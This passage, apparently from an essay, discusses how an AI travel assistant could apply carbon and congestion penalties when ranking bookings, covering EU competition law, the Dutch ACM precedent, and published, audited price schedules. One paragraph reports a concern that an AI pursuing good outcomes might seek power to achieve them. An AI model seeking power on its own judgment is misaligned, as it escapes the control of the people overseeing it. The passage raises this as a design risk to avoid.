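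Asking users also leaves out most of the people harmed. Suppose users bear a tenth of the climate damage. When everyone switches to B, users gain $1.85 for each $15 they spend, so they would approve only if they cared about the damage to everyone else. The test protects users from the company's values, but a farmer who has never used the assistant is protected only by users' goodwill. The authority for a carbon price must therefore come from a public process that includes people like the farmer.

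Davidson and MacAskill also worry that an AI system pursuing good outcomes might seek power to achieve them. They prefer simple rules, and want humans and separate AI systems to reason about consequences before deployment. A published price in a ranking tool fits that advice, because experts estimate the damage and the assistant only subtracts their estimate. A carbon penalty in the reward for long, open-ended tasks looks more like the kind of goal they want to avoid.

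### Whether rivals may agree on a price

A provider that adds a penalty may lose users if its rivals don't, which makes an agreement between them attractive. But such an agreement could be illegal in the EU, where Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition.

One close precedent is a 2021 plan by Dutch grid operators to agree on a carbon price for comparing investments, initially €50 a tonne and soon €100. Nobody would pay this price. Like an assistant's penalty, it was only for ranking options. *System operators can collaborate in order to reduce CO2 emissions* explains why the Dutch competition authority, ACM, allowed the agreement. ACM judged that a €50 price would have too small an effect to restrict competition. A higher price might restrict it, but ACM reasoned that the benefits would outweigh the costs, consumers would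 get a fair share of them, and enough competition would remain. The operators planned to follow Dutch research agencies' figures when they raised the price. However, rival assistants compete for the same users, unlike regional grid operators, which serve different households.

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines set out when competitors may adopt a common sustainability standard. They can't use it to disguise price fixing, and they can't agree on how to pass the extra costs on to customers. A standard is unlikely to cause problems if it meets six conditions:

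- The process is transparent and open to all interested competitors.
- Companies that stay out face no obligation to comply.
- Participants can apply higher standards, so a common carbon price would have to be a minimum.
- Participants exchange no more sensitive information than the standard needs.
- Outsiders can adopt the standard later.
- Either prices don't rise significantly and quality doesn't fall significantly, or the participants have at most 20% of any affected market.

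The 20% option would defeat the purpose, because users could move to the other 80% of the market. The Commission makes a similar point about washing machines, where buyers can go to the other eight producers if only two of ten drop their most polluting models. Providers would therefore probably rely on showing that prices don't rise significantly. That might be possible because, although a $15 increase on a $400 fare is nearly 4%, many bookings wouldn't change at all.

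An agreement that misses a condition can still be lawful, but if it restricts competition, the benefits to consumers in the affected market must outweigh their losses. For carbon, that comparison is again $1.85 against $15. The companies could also count what travellers would willingly pay for a cleaner flight, but not benefits to farmers elsewhere. A common congestion penalty would have a much better case, because drivers in a congested city are both the customers and the main beneficiaries.

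Companies can ask the European Commission for informal guidance on a sustainability agreement before they act. Squire Patton Boggs' *European Commission issues informal guidance on a sustainability agreement* describes the first such letter, which cleared a joint plan by port terminal operators for five years, subject to safeguards. Companies also aren't liable for an agreement that a public authority compels them to make, although encouragement from an authority isn't enough. And a provider that independently decides to use an expert body's published price hasn't made an agreement with its rivals.

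### A procedure that outsiders can check

Whoever decides, the provider should publish a schedule with one entry for each harm. An entry for carbon dioxide might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Damage per tonne | $185, the mean from GIVE |
| Value choices | 2% discount rate, no equity weights |
| Price under other choices | $308 at 1.5%, $118 at 2.5% |
| Scope | Damage worldwide, excluding contrails |
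| Strength | 100% by default, and users can change it |
| Subtracted | Carbon taxes and permit costs already in the fare |
| Decided by | Expert body (damage), citizens' panel (values and scope), provider (default strength) |
| Next review | Two years after publication |

Listing the decisions separately lets a critic dispute the discount rate without rejecting the climate model. If the provider departs from the expert body's figure, it should publish its reasons, as New Zealand's government does in the Ministry for the Environment's *2025 Report on Reasons for Differences between Prescribed NZ ETS Limits* (2025).

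Fixed review dates make it harder to change a price when it becomes inconvenient. New Zealand updates its emissions trading settings every year, and the Ministry for the Environment wants to do so every two years to support market stability. Two years seems reasonable for carbon. Congestion charges change with traffic, so their schedule should fix the formula and the value of time instead of the charge itself.

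An outside auditor should then check that the assistant applies the published prices, using test bookings that the provider hasn't seen. The auditor also needs the commission data, because the assistant could apply the correct carbon price and still favour a partner airline in some other way.

People who have never used the assistant must be able to challenge an entry, and they need more than a reply. The US government took comments on its carbon estimates until February 2014, and the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon (2015) answered them in July 2015. A critic at the Cato Institute, who had submitted comments himself, complains that the group adopted none of the 140 substantive sets it received. Several participants told GAO that earlier comments had helped prompt the 2013 revision, but the group was still judging objections to its own work.

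An outside reviewer would be better, with a power like the New Zealand judge's to send back a decision when the reasons don't support it. A case about carbon can wait a few months with little harm, but a resident whose street suddenly fills with diverted cars needs an answer within days, so the reviewer should be able to suspend a detour while the case is open.
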